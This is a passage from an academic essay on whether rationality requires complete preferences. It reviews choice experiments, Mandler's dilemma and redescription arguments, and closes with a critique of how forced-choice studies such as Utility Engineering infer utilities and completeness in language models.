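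Two other findings limit what one can conclude about forced choice. In a separate experiment with pairs of money lotteries, the researchers found no significant overall difference in consistency between forced and free choice. In the headset experiment, the forced group's odds of making an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, so some of their early inconsistency may have come from people still discovering what they liked.

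### When people may pick several options

Georgios Gerasimou, one of the researchers in the headset study, had earlier proposed a model that links deferral to gaps. In this model, a person defers unless the menu contains an optimal option. The two-score agent would take a+ from {a, a+} but defer when offered {a, b}, {a+, b} or {a, a+, b}. The summing agent would never defer.

Deferral could therefore reveal gaps in people's preferences that forced choices from menus cannot, such as the gap between a and b when the only other flat is the much worse d. But the method depends on the strong assumption that people never choose a merely maximal option when they could defer.

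Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, tested this model against two others. One is utility maximisation with ties allowed. In the other, people with incomplete preferences accept all the maximal options, as Eliaz and Ok suggest. Subjects saw 50 menus of two to four pairs of gift cards and could tick as many pairs as they liked. One group could also defer. Gerasimou counted how many of a subject's decisions would have to change to fit each model perfectly, scoring a partly correct set of ticks as a fraction of a mistake. He accepted a model for a subject if it required five changes or fewer.

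About 55% of subjects fitted one of the models this well. Utility maximisation was the best model for 33% and incomplete preferences for 22%. Earlier drafts of the work, among them *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou 2021), give the results by group:

| Best model | Forced choice (138 people) | Free choice (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation | 44% | 22% |
| Incomplete preferences, accepting all maximal options | 12% | 5% |
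| Incomplete preferences, deferring unless an option is optimal | 0% | 27% |
| None of these | 44% | 45% |

An economist who saw only the forced group would find few people with incomplete preferences. In the free group, 51% of people deferred at least once, and 13% made perfectly consistent choices when they chose, compared with 4% of the forced group. But the free group took part in September 2019 and the forced group in January 2020 and September 2021, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

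The classification was also unstable. Among the 74 people in the free group whose choices fitted some model well, only 15 had the same best-fitting model in each half of the session and overall. Another 17 moved from incomplete preferences to utility maximisation, which might mean that they had worked out their preferences, but eight moved the other way.

The payment rule may have hidden some indecision. Gerasimou drew one menu for each subject, who received a pair of gift cards from it and up to £2.40 in cash. Subjects who had deferred at that menu made their choice then and received £2.10. Those who had ticked some of the options, but not all, could choose among their ticked options and keep the full £2.40. At a menu of three, a subject could therefore tick two options and postpone the choice between them without losing any money, and she would look indifferent between them even if she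 had a gap in her preferences. At a menu of two, she could keep the choice open only by paying 30p to defer, because if she ticked both she would get one at random. This may help explain why people deferred at 12% of menus of two but only 4% of menus of four.

People in the forced group seem to have been doing something other than reporting ties. They ticked both options at 16% of menus of two, but exactly two options at 47% of menus of three. Transitive indifference can't produce both figures. If ticking both options of a pair means that they tie, the average person had 2.4 tied pairs. Each pair appears in four of the 20 menus of three, so tied pairs appeared 9.7 times in those menus. People ticked all three options at 1.3 of these menus on average, which accounts for 3.9 of the appearances, since each such menu contains three tied pairs. That leaves at most 5.8 menus, or 29%, with exactly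 two tied options.

### Evidence against incomplete preferences

*Identifying Choice Correspondences* (Bouacida 2021) gives a different explanation for such ticks. Bouacida offered 214 people four paid tasks: adding numbers, checking spelling, copying and a memory task. They could accept several tasks from each of the 11 possible menus, and a random draw decided which accepted task they would do. They went through the menus once without a bonus and once with a bonus of up to one cent, which grew with the number of tasks they accepted.

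With the bonus, 40% of people satisfied the weak axiom of revealed preference. Allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more of the data, and allowing for differences too small to notice explained hardly any more. When Bouacida made people pick a single task, 57% satisfied the axiom, so people in this experiment were less consistent when they could choose several. The comparison is not quite fair, because someone who lists every acceptable option has more ways to contradict herself than someone who names one.

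A model with complete preferences did explain the data in 96% of cases. In this model, a person accepts her higher-ranked options, and the menu affects how many. Suppose she ranks x above y and y above z. She may accept only x from {x, y}, but both x and y from {x, y, z}. She then breaks the axiom although her preferences are complete. Gerasimou's subjects may have done something similar, since on average they ticked about half of the options on a menu.

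To earn the bonus of a fraction of a cent, someone might add a task that she likes slightly less, which would then look tied or unranked. Without a bonus, an indifferent person has no reason to list more than one task, so a tie can look like a strict preference. Bouacida therefore treated the choices without a bonus as a lower bound on what people found acceptable, and the choices with it as an upper bound. The two agreed at every menu for 18% of people, and 97% of these satisfied the axiom. But people who give the same answers twice are likely to be unusually consistent.

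These results don't show that Bouacida's subjects had complete preferences. The subjects could not defer, and with only four tasks there were few third options that could expose a gap, so some people whose choices fitted complete preferences may have had gaps that looked like ties. But such gaps can't explain why the other 60% broke the axiom. The study is therefore good evidence against treating inconsistent choices as a sign of incomplete preferences.

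Random draws add another complication, because some people may like leaving a decision to chance. In Cettolin and Riedl's experiments, reported in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, people could let a random device choose between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds. The choices of about half the participants did not fit a standard class of models with complete preferences. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, Cettolin and Riedl then asked people to pay a small amount for the random device. Among those who had used it more than once, half always refused, as one would expect if they were undecided. About a third always paid, which suggests that they wanted the randomness itself. The economist Jack Adeney doubts that this taste is common. In *Motivating Mixtures* (2026), he found that less than 15% of his observations fitted models in which people like mixtures for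 their own sake.

### Asking people whether they know

Nielsen and Rigotti asked people directly how they ranked pairs of gambles. Their 639 subjects, recruited online, compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 if it was a verb and $9 if it wasn't. Subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. They also made the same 50 comparisons in a forced-choice version, where they had to rank one gamble higher.

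In the free version, Nielsen and Rigotti told subjects that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and pick a gamble for them from a pair they had not seen. Subjects did not receive the gambles they ranked higher. The algorithm would ignore any comparison they answered with "I don't know", which was meant to lead them to withhold answers that might mislead it.

In this version, 39% of people said "I don't know" at least once, but those who did gave that answer only 3.3 times out of 50 on average. It made up about 3% of all answers. Subjects distinguished it from a tie. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% called the two the same and less than 1% said they didn't know. They tended to report ties between similar gambles and to say "I don't know" when the gambles' payoffs were far apart. This suggests that large trade-offs are harder to judge than small ones.

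Most of the indecision seems to have concerned how much risk people wanted to take rather than what the odds were. Of the people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% still reported not knowing, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When the researchers replaced the dictionary with cards whose odds were known, 37% reported not knowing.

Subjects had only a weak incentive to answer carefully. One answer in 50 barely changes what an algorithm infers, so a subject could say "I don't know" to avoid a tiresome comparison and lose almost nothing. Another might guess when undecided, believing that the algorithm would work better with more answers, and so hide a gap in her preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti concede that their method doesn't guarantee honest answers in theory, but they found no sign of manipulation. "I don't know" is also ambiguous, because someone who doesn't know how she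 ranks two gambles may have a ranking that she hasn't yet discovered. In a further test with 200 people, the researchers concealed some payoffs and made other gambles deliberately complicated, and 76% said "I don't know" at least once. The answer can evidently reflect missing information or confusion as well as a gap in preferences.

The forced version allowed a second, much higher estimate of how many people have incomplete preferences. When subjects had reported a strict preference in the free version, they chose the other gamble 14% of the time in the forced version, and almost everyone did this at least once. If each reversal reflects a gap in preferences that the person was unaware of, 98% of people had incomplete preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti support this reading by showing that reversals were most common in the comparisons where the most people said "I don't know", with correlations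 of about 0.8. But people with complete preferences who sometimes make mistakes would produce the same pattern, because they would reverse most often when the gambles were close in value, and others would find those comparisons hard too. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't rule this out, so the 98% estimate is poor evidence that people's preferences are incomplete.

Forced choices also violated transitivity more often, at a rate of 4.0%, compared with 1.7% for strict preferences in the free version, or 3.3% once ties are included. Indecision seems to explain only a small part of this difference. Of the forced violations, 29% involved a pair that the subject had called tied or unranked in the free version, but so did 22% of the comparisons without a violation. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that in simple decisions like these, forced choices are a fairly good guide to people's tastes.

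### Deferral as one more option

An economist who defines preference as choice can accept all these results by saying that a forced choice from {x, y} reveals how someone ranks x and y, and that deferral reveals only a preference for waiting. But she has to decide which choices count, because people may choose differently when they are allowed to wait. In the headset study, this mattered most for indecisive people, whose forced choices were often too inconsistent to reveal any ranking.

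She might instead treat deferral as one more option, so that every response is a choice. One of the subjects whom Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe shows what this would cost. Call four of the headsets v, w, y and z:

| Menu | Response |
|---|---|
| {v, w, y} | Takes v |
| {w, y, z} | Takes z |
| {v, z} | Defers |
| {v, w, y, z} | Defers |

Gerasimou's model explains these responses easily. The subject prefers both v and z to w and y, but has a gap between v and z. She picks a headset when one is optimal and waits when none is.

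If "wait" counts as an ordinary option on every menu, she takes v on the first menu when she could have waited, and waits on the third when she could have taken v. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, so no utility function can represent her choices, even though her choices of headsets never conflict. As with the two-score agent, removing the gap by definition makes a consistent chooser count as inconsistent.

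The economist can avoid this result by counting "keep v and z open" and "keep v, w and y open" as separate options, since they let the subject choose later from different headsets. Her choices then no longer conflict. But each kind of waiting now appears on only one menu, so no pattern of deferrals could count as inconsistent. To make this description testable, the economist needs a theory of what waiting is worth, for example one based on what the subject expects to learn about her own tastes. Such a theory relies on the psychology that the choice-based reading was supposed to leave out.

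## Whether completeness can still be a requirement of rationality

Economists usually present completeness and transitivity as the two basic requirements of rational preference, but completeness has long been the more doubtful. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1962 that completeness, like some other axioms of utility theory, is inaccurate as a description of real life, but that unlike them it is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Aumann asked whether rationality really demands a definite preference between every pair of lotteries. On the choice-based reading, anyone who always chooses has complete preferences. This seems to answer Aumann, but only by making completeness a requirement that nobody could fail to meet.

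### A requirement that nobody can break

Rationality can require something of an agent only if the agent can fail to do it. People can have cyclic preferences, so rationality can require them not to. But if "weakly prefers" just means "would be willing to take", people who always choose can't fail to have complete preferences, so completeness can't be a requirement of rationality for them.

This also undermines a common argument for completeness, which is that agents with gaps in their preferences can lose out through a series of trades. The argument supposes that an agent has a gap, such as the two-score agent's gap between b and each of a and a+. If completeness is true by definition, no agent has a gap, so the argument applies to no one. A choice-based theorist can still describe the losing trades, but she has to treat them as a danger of intransitive preferences. So she can't say both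 that choosing guarantees completeness and that agents should take care to have complete preferences.

Reading completeness as a rule against failing to choose might make it a requirement that agents can break, but it would not give them a reason to compare location with size. Buridan's ass broke this rule when it took neither haystack and starved. The rule is good advice, but the two-score agent follows it easily by taking any maximal option.

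In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) call the completeness of a consumer's revealed preferences "almost a truism". But they add in a footnote that the axiom isn't vacuous, because it implicitly requires people to make the same choices under the same conditions. They also note that, unlike most other axioms, it can't be refuted by a single choice between two options.

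An agent can violate this requirement of constancy, but constancy is different from completeness. A summing agent that tosses a coin between a and b violates constancy, even though it has compared the flats and found them equally good. A two-score agent has no overall comparison of the flats, but it satisfies constancy if it always takes the one in the better location. If an economist records every option that an agent is willing to take, the coin-tosser also satisfies constancy.

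### Where the content goes

The demand for comparisons remains, though, and we can find it by defining a *revealed relation* from strict preference alone. On this definition, x is revealed at least as good as y when the agent does not strictly prefer y to x.

This relation would leave x and y unranked only if the agent strictly preferred each to the other. So it is complete exactly when strict preference is *asymmetric*, meaning that this never happens. This is a weak requirement, since even an agent with no strict preferences would satisfy it.

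For the revealed relation to be transitive, strict preference must also be *negatively transitive*, meaning that if an agent strictly prefers neither x to y nor y to z, then it does not strictly prefer x to z. Substituting the definition of the revealed relation into the definition of transitivity gives this condition, with the letters in reverse order.

Equivalently, the condition requires that if the agent strictly prefers x to z, then for any third option y, it strictly prefers x to y or y to z.

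The two-score agent strictly prefers a+ = (7, 3) to a = (6, 2). Let the third option be b = (2, 6). Negative transitivity requires the agent to prefer a+ to b or b to a, and it does neither. Its revealed relation therefore looks like this:

| Pair | Strict preference | Revealed relation |
|---|---|---|
| a+ and a | For a+ | a+ is at least as good as a, but not the reverse |
| a and b | None | Each is at least as good as the other |
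| a+ and b | None | Each is at least as good as the other |

The relation is complete because it ranks every pair, but the chain from a to b to a+ violates transitivity, as it did under the choice-based definition. The summing agent passes the same test because it prefers a+ to b.

Gray's lecture slides, *The Basic Rationality Postulates*, list asymmetry and negative transitivity as one version of the postulates, and completeness and transitivity as another. The two versions are equivalent if weak preference is the absence of a strict preference the other way, but they need not be equivalent on the evaluative reading. The two-score agent's weak preferences are transitive, and its strict preferences are asymmetric but not negatively transitive.

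So transitivity now includes most of what completeness used to require, but not all of it. If the only flats are a, b and d = (1, 1), the two-score agent satisfies negative transitivity despite its gap between a and b, because it prefers both of them to d. For an agent whose weak preferences are transitive, negative transitivity rules out a gap between two options exactly when the agent prefers a third option to only one of them, or only one of them to the third option.

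It isn't obvious why a rational agent should satisfy negative transitivity. Gray discusses the argument that transitivity is a basic conceptual truth about judgements, which everyone grasps at once, and replies that it is extremely difficult to know what is a conceptual truth. Even if the argument works, it is about judgements that one thing is better than another, while negative transitivity is about the absence of such judgements. An agent that has no preference for a+ over b, and none for b over a, has not thereby made any judgement about a+ and a.

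### Mandler's dilemma

The economist Michael Mandler has turned this into a dilemma for the standard theory. He states it in the subtitle of his essay *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001): "rationality implies completeness or transitivity but not both". He returned to the subject in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) and restated the dilemma in *Marginal Utility Matters*, the introduction to his 2025 book.

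Suppose first that preferences are an agent's judgements about its own well-being. There is then a good argument for transitivity. If an agent judges x better than y, y better than z and z better than x, it will pay a small sum for each swap and end up with the option it started with, but less money. Mandler finds no such argument for completeness, because an agent can avoid harmful trades by refusing to swap options that it can't rank.

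Now suppose that preferences are choices. Completeness then holds automatically, but the argument for transitivity no longer works. An agent that refuses such swaps keeps whichever of a+ and b it already has, and does the same with a and b. If we count its choices as preferences, b ties with both a and a+, although a+ is better than a, so the agent's revealed preferences are intransitive. But the refusals that make them intransitive also stop the agent from swapping a+ for b and then b for a, which would leave it worse off.

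For the two-score agent, the result is:

| What "preference" refers to | Complete? | Transitive? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's judgements | No | Yes |
| The agent's choices from pairs | Yes | No |

A utility function requires the same preferences to be both complete and transitive, which means a yes in both columns of the same row. Persuasive arguments for each axiom separately don't establish this. The first is that an agent always chooses something, so its preferences are complete. The second is that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited, so a rational agent's preferences are transitive. Together they seem to show that a rational agent has a utility function, at least over finitely many options. But "preferences" refers to choices in the first argument and to judgements in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The two-score agent's choices are complete and its judgements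 are transitive, but neither has both properties, so the agent has no utility function.

Mandler thinks economists ended up in this position because they dropped the psychology that had once supported completeness. Many nineteenth-century economists believed that people choose by comparing amounts of pleasure. If so, people can rank any two options, because one amount is always at least as large as the other. But William Stanley Jevons, a founder of this approach, applied it to small, self-contained problems, such as how to ration food on an ocean voyage, and did not suggest that people could compare very different pleasures. Later economists stopped believing in measurable pleasure but kept completeness, and extended it to much harder comparisons between plans for a lifetime of consumption in every possible state of the world.

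The dilemma doesn't show anything wrong with having judgements that are both complete and transitive. The summing agent has such judgements, and any agent with transitive judgements could adopt a completion and choose by it. Mandler claims that rationality permits this but doesn't require it.

His argument depends on testing rationality by whether an agent's decisions leave it worse off by its own standards. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, claims that on either definition of preference, an agent can violate the axioms and still pass this test. That claim is slightly overstated for agents that simply stay put. As the case of the landlord's excellent flat showed, an agent that never moves from a to b can miss something better, so it has to look ahead as well as be cautious. But to look ahead, it only has to see that moving to b leads to something better than a, which doesn't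 require ranking a against b.

Bradley goes further than Mandler and argues that if rationality doesn't require completeness, it doesn't require transitivity either. When an agent weakly prefers x to y and y to z, transitivity requires it to compare x with z. Bradley sees no reason why an agent with no general duty to compare options should have to compare these two. It only has to avoid strictly preferring z to x. He replaces transitivity with Suzumura consistency, which forbids cycles of weak preference in which at least one preference is strict. This is enough to protect an agent from money pumps, and it guarantees that some complete and transitive ranking extends the agent's preferences.

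A choice-based theorist can't escape the dilemma by adopting Bradley's weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, because it is equivalent to transitivity when a relation is complete. The two-score agent's judgements satisfy this condition, but its revealed relation does not, because a, b and a+ form a cycle that the condition forbids.

### A problem about risk

Lotteries provide a better argument for complete judgements than harmful trades do. Suppose the two-score agent lives in flat c = (3, 3). It has a gap between c and a, because a is better on location but worse on size, and between c and b for the opposite reason. Someone offers to replace c with a if a coin lands heads and with b if it lands tails. The agent's average scores would be (4, 4), which beat (3, 3) on both criteria. If it cares only about average scores, it should accept. But whichever way the coin lands, it will end up in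 a flat that it doesn't prefer to the one it gave up.

Lederman gives a similar example with apples and oranges, and proposes a principle called *Negative Dominance*. It requires that if you strictly prefer one lottery to another, you also strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The two-score agent violates this principle by accepting the coin toss.

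Lederman proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, Negative Dominance conflicts with a group of other plausible axioms. One of them is *Independence*, a standard part of expected utility theory. It requires you to prefer one lottery to another exactly when you would still prefer it after mixing both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

Complete preferences avoid the conflict. The summing agent gives a and b a total of 8 each and c a total of 6, so it prefers either outcome of the toss to staying in c and can accept the toss. This could be a reason to think that rational agents should have complete preferences. Lederman instead gives up Independence and shows that a theory with Negative Dominance and incomplete preferences is consistent.

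The conflict shows that incompleteness has a drawback, since an agent with incomplete preferences may have to give up a principle it would like to keep. It gives weaker support to the claim that the agent ought to complete them, because someone who can't tell how much extra size would make up for a worse location won't find out by learning that having an answer would simplify her attitude to lotteries.

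Relabelling the gaps as ties doesn't help either. The agent would then regard c as at least as good as both a and b, yet strictly prefer a lottery between a and b to c. That violates the even more basic principle that a lottery can't be better than an option that is at least as good as each of the lottery's possible outcomes.

### Two relations instead of one

Gilboa and colleagues think that a single preference relation can't serve every purpose decision theorists expect it to. They imagine a policymaker deciding on, say, environmental policy. She doesn't start with preferences about every possible policy but is trying to form them, so she reaches completeness only at the end, if at all.

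They therefore give her two relations. The first contains her *objectively rational* preferences, which are those she could convince any reasonable person she is right about, given her goals. It will often be incomplete, because the evidence leaves many questions open. The second contains her *subjectively rational* preferences, which are those nobody could convince her she is wrong about. It is complete and guides her choices.

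In their model, the policymaker knows what she values but has several probability estimates that she can't choose between. One option is objectively at least as good as another if its expected utility is at least as high on every estimate. It is subjectively at least as good if its lowest expected utility across the estimates is at least as high as the other option's lowest.

We can adapt the flats to show how the two relations differ. Suppose a tenant's employer may move to another part of town, and she has two reasonable estimates of how likely that is. Let a flat's two scores now stand for its expected utility on each estimate:

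| Flat | Expected utilities | Lowest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a+ | 7 and 3 | 3 | 10 |
| a | 6 and 2 | 2 | 8 |
| b | 2 and 6 | 2 | 8 |
| c | 3 and 3 | 3 | 6 |

Her objective relation is the same as the two-score agent's ranking, which doesn't rank b against any of the other flats. Her subjective relation ranks the flats by the column of lowest values, so it is complete and transitive. It ranks c above both a and b, whereas the summing agent ranks c below them. Neither ranking contradicts her objective judgements about these four flats, so those judgements don't determine which one she should use.

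Gilboa and colleagues give the usual reason for requiring the second relation to be complete, that "eventually, a decision will be made". They say that without completeness the policymaker would be caught in indecision. But as Sen's examples show, a policymaker with incomplete preferences can sensibly choose any maximal option.

Their other reason is better. If a theory contains only the policymaker's well-argued preferences, it gives her no guidance on the remaining cases, and her actual decisions may be foolish or inconsistent, however carefully those preferences were worked out. This is a good reason for her to have some policy for dealing with gaps, but it doesn't follow that the policy must be a complete ranking.

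Gilboa and colleagues' comparison with the law helps to explain why. In a criminal trial, often neither guilt nor innocence can be proved, and the court then acquits. A civil court has no obvious default, so it has to find for one side even when the case is close. A tenant who stays in her flat unless another is clearly better acts like the criminal court. If she has no current flat, she is more like the civil court, but even then she only has to choose between the flats on offer.

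*Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, similarly separates the theory of preference from an "implementation theory" about how to act on the preferences one has. It rejects completeness as psychologically implausible and not normatively compelling. An agent whose preferences have gaps can follow a conservative policy of keeping what it has, or a "coherently arbitrary" one. The article uses this conservatism to explain the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. It places the cause in how people act on their preferences, whereas psychologists usually say that losses weigh more heavily than gains when people evaluate their options.

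Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, also use two relations, but let the complete one be intransitive. Their first relation contains the comparisons that an agent finds easy. The second, complete relation records what the agent chooses from pairs, including hard ones. They require the second to preserve every judgement in the first. They also require that if the agent easily ranks x at least as high as y, and would choose y over z, then it must be willing to choose x over z. The same holds if the easy comparison is between y and z instead.

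The two-score agent meets these conditions if it is willing to take either flat whenever it has a gap. But an agent with the same judgements fails them if it always takes a over b and b over a+. It finds a+ obviously better than a, and it would take a over b, so it should be willing to take a+ over b, but it always takes b.

An agent can break this requirement. The requirement also seems reasonable, since it is odd to choose a flat over a+ when one would choose a over that same flat. Completeness is not a comparable requirement, because Nishimura and Ok assume that the second relation is complete, since it describes what the agent does when it has to choose.

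### A theory that only describes

A defender of the choice-based reading might reply that, as Thoma and others see it, the axioms describe a consistent pattern of choice and were never meant to guide anyone. A description can include things that are true by definition, so it would be no objection that completeness is empty.

This answers the charge of emptiness, but only by giving up the claim that completeness is a requirement of rationality. Completeness becomes part of how economists record choices. Transitivity is then a hypothesis about how people and other agents behave, and the two-score agent is a counterexample. Someone who defends completeness in this way can't also say that an agent with gaps is making a mistake, or that a sufficiently intelligent agent would learn to remove them.

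The defender is right that completeness never gave much guidance. Gilboa and colleagues point out that an adviser can use transitivity as a rule of inference. If the policymaker already prefers f to g and g to h, the adviser can tell her that she should also prefer f to h. But completeness only requires her to have some attitude to a pair of policies, and doesn't specify which. In their example, an expert on decision theory persuades a policymaker that she ought to have a probability for the world warming by two degrees within five years, but the axioms don't determine what that probability should be.

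Economists also find it hard to do without norms altogether. Mandler says they usually respond to evidence against the axioms with "who cares what is labeled rational, what matters is behavior". He replies that the label affects what we should predict. If people stick with what they have by mistake, we might expect them to stop once they have time to reflect or something to gain, but not if they do it to protect themselves. Two economists who agree about every choice someone has made so far could therefore make different predictions about what she will do next year, because they disagree about whether she is making a mistake.

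The claim that the theory describes only consistency faces a deeper difficulty. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that the idea of purely internal consistency is confused, because we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as the person's aims, values or norms.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells one of Sen's examples. Your host offers you two pieces of fruit and will eat the one you leave. You take a big apple rather than an orange, and an orange rather than a small apple, but between the two apples you politely take the small one. Your choices form a cycle if the options are just pieces of fruit, but there is nothing wrong with them if the options include what you leave for your host. Someone who made the same choices alone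 in a shop would be much harder to understand, even though a record of the fruit taken and left would be the same in both cases.

### Redescribing the outcomes

Describing options in more detail was also Thoma's remedy in the case of coffee one day and tea the next. It makes sense in both cases, but it's hard to know where to stop. The philosopher John Broome illustrates this difficulty with the case of Maurice, which Mamou also discusses. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But between mountaineering and staying at home, he chooses mountaineering.

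Maurice denies that this is a cycle. He says staying at home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. He therefore counts staying at home as two different options, and can rank all four from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, home instead of mountaineering.

If Maurice can do this, so can anyone. Whenever someone's choices form a cycle, we can remove it by counting one of the options as two different options. Transitivity then rules out nothing, just as completeness ruled out nothing on the choice-based reading.

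In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome uses this against a view that descends from David Hume. Hume held that no preference is contrary to reason in itself, not even preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean agrees but adds that preferences must be consistent with one another. Broome replies that consistency rules out nothing unless we can sometimes say that two descriptions don't differ in any way that could justify a preference. For instance, we might say that rationality requires Maurice to be indifferent between the two ways of staying at home. But a Humean can't accept this, because it is a demand on a particular preference. As Mamou quotes him, Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must "either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

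Suppose we redescribe each of the three flats to include the flat the agent turned down to get it. There are now six options, such as "a instead of b" and "a instead of a+". They form 15 pairs, but the agent can choose within only three of them, because "a instead of b" is available only when the alternative is "b instead of a". No option appears in more than one of these three pairs, so the revealed relation can't be intransitive. But no choice could ever settle the other 12 pairs, so the argument that an agent has complete preferences because it always chooses something doesn't apply to them.

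So a choice-based theorist who uses redescription to preserve transitivity can no longer guarantee completeness. She could invent a ranking for the remaining 12 pairs, and many rankings would fit, but she couldn't claim to have found it in the agent's choices.

The philosopher James Dreier has a less drastic answer than Broome's. In Mamou's account, he would ask Maurice whether he really cares about what he is turning down. If Maurice would rather turn down Rome and stay at home than go mountaineering, his ranking is genuine. If he had failed to notice the cycle, he is irrational. The question is sensible, but it compares two options that Maurice could never choose between, so only someone who thinks that preferences are more than choices can ask it.

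Mamou objects that Dreier's test can give the wrong result. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. She fails the test because she would rather ski than stay at home, whatever the alternative, yet her choices seem just as reasonable as Maurice's. Mamou thinks decision theory takes for granted a description that includes everything relevant to the agent. It can't determine whether a description is good, so we need a separate theory for that. If such a theory can be found, it would save the moderate Humean from Broome's argument.

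The problem extends from transitivity to the whole of expected utility theory. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that if outcomes can be entire histories of the world, any behaviour maximises expected utility under a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent always does what it is disposed to do, and 0 to all the others. Even a robot that only twitches then maximises expected utility. Shah was replying to the argument that advanced AI systems will pursue goals because they will avoid incoherent behaviour. If twitching counts as coherent, we can't tell from coherence alone whether a system has goals.

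Shah's construction gives the two-score agent a utility function too, and therefore complete and transitive preferences over histories. On the choice-based reading, Gilboa and colleagues found only a little content in completeness, namely that an agent must make the same choices under the same conditions. Shah's construction removes even that content, because conditions described in enough detail never recur.

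Mandler objects to preferences that change with what people own out of a similar worry about theories that no behaviour could refute. His own theory explains all of an agent's choices over time with a single set of judgements, so those choices could prove it wrong.

We get a claim that could be false only if we limit how finely we describe the options. If the two-score agent cares only about location and size, then "a instead of b" and "a instead of a+" are the same flat. The six options become three again, the revealed relation is intransitive, and no utility function over flats fits the agent's choices. But we can justify that description only by saying what the agent cares about, and someone who knows only its choices could just as well keep all six options.

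## Inferring a language model's preferences from forced choices

Language models are convenient subjects for the tests described so far. A researcher can ask a model the same question thousands of times and start afresh each time, so its answers don't depend on what it has already turned down. But most studies of these models' preferences use forced choices, in which the model must answer "A" or "B" and can't decline or report a tie.

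### From answers to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used forced choices to argue that language models have coherent values, and that these become more coherent as models become more capable. They compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and tested 23 models in four steps:

1. They showed the model two outcomes, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only a letter.
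2. They asked each question ten times in each order and recorded how many of the 20 answers favoured each outcome.
3. They repeated this for a sample of pairs, concentrating on those that looked close. Their default sample for 500 outcomes is about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.
4. They fitted a utility model to the results and checked how well it predicted choices between pairs they had left out.

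The utility model, which is named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, treats the utility of each outcome x as a random quantity with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). On each occasion the outcome with the higher utility wins, so the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are equal, the probability is 50%.

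The fitted utilities predicted 92% of the held-out choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when the researchers changed the language, the wording or the labels.

These models only state a preference and don't receive anything as a result. But the inference from their answers follows the frequency version of the choice-based argument, in which consistent choices reveal a strict preference and mixed choices reveal indifference. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might not decide between some outcomes, which would leave "preferential gaps". Their data can't represent such a gap, because every pair they test gets a percentage, and the utility model turns every percentage into a comparison of utilities.

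### Decisiveness as a measure of completeness

Mazeika and colleagues measure completeness using a model's *average confidence*. For each pair of outcomes, they take the share of answers that favour the more popular one, then average over pairs. GPT-4o scored 90.3% and the random model 58.7%. A fair coin tossed 20 times for each pair would score about 59%, because 20 tosses rarely split exactly evenly. Larger models were more decisive, which the researchers interpret as "a form of emerging completeness". They call average confidence a proxy and add that decisive preferences might still be arbitrary.

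The proxy has a more basic problem, which is that it counts ties against completeness. An indifferent agent satisfies completeness but gives mixed answers. An agent with a gap can be perfectly decisive if it always settles the gap in the same way. The following table shows how the two example agents would score on the three flats a = (6, 2), a+ = (7, 3) and b = (2, 6):

| Agent | If it has no strict preference, it | a+ or a | a or b | a+ or b | Average confidence |
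|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-score | Takes the better location | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Summing | Tosses a coin | 100% | 59% | 100% | 86% |
| Summing | Takes the first option listed | 100% | 50% | 100% | 83% |
| Two-score | Tosses a coin | 100% | 59% | 59% | 73% |
| Two-score | Takes the first option listed | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |

The only agent with a perfect score has two preference gaps, while the summing agent loses points for its tie even though its preferences are complete. So if larger models are more decisive, the reason may be fewer gaps, fewer ties, or more consistent habits.

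### Can the fitted utilities reveal a gap?

One might expect a preference gap to produce a poor fit, because the two-score agent tosses a coin when choosing between b and a or between b and a+, but always chooses a+ over a.

But the Thurstonian model can get around this by making b's utility very variable. Suppose a and b have mean 0 and a+ has mean 2, with standard deviations of 0.5 for a and a+ and 20 for b. The model then predicts that the agent will choose a+ over a 99.8% of the time, a over b 50% of the time, and a+ over b 54% of the time. With 20 answers per pair, nobody could distinguish these predictions from the agent's real behaviour, so the model can represent the gap as noise in b's utility.

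Improving both flats makes this harder. If the agent also reliably takes an improved flat b+ over b, then b's utility can't vary so much. In the Thurstonian model, if each improved flat beats its original 99% of the time, then at least one of the four choices between an a flat and a b flat must go the same way at least 79% of the time, so the model can't fit an agent that splits evenly on all four. A researcher could therefore detect some gaps from how well the model fits, but only by including small improvements to both options and looking at those pairs separately.

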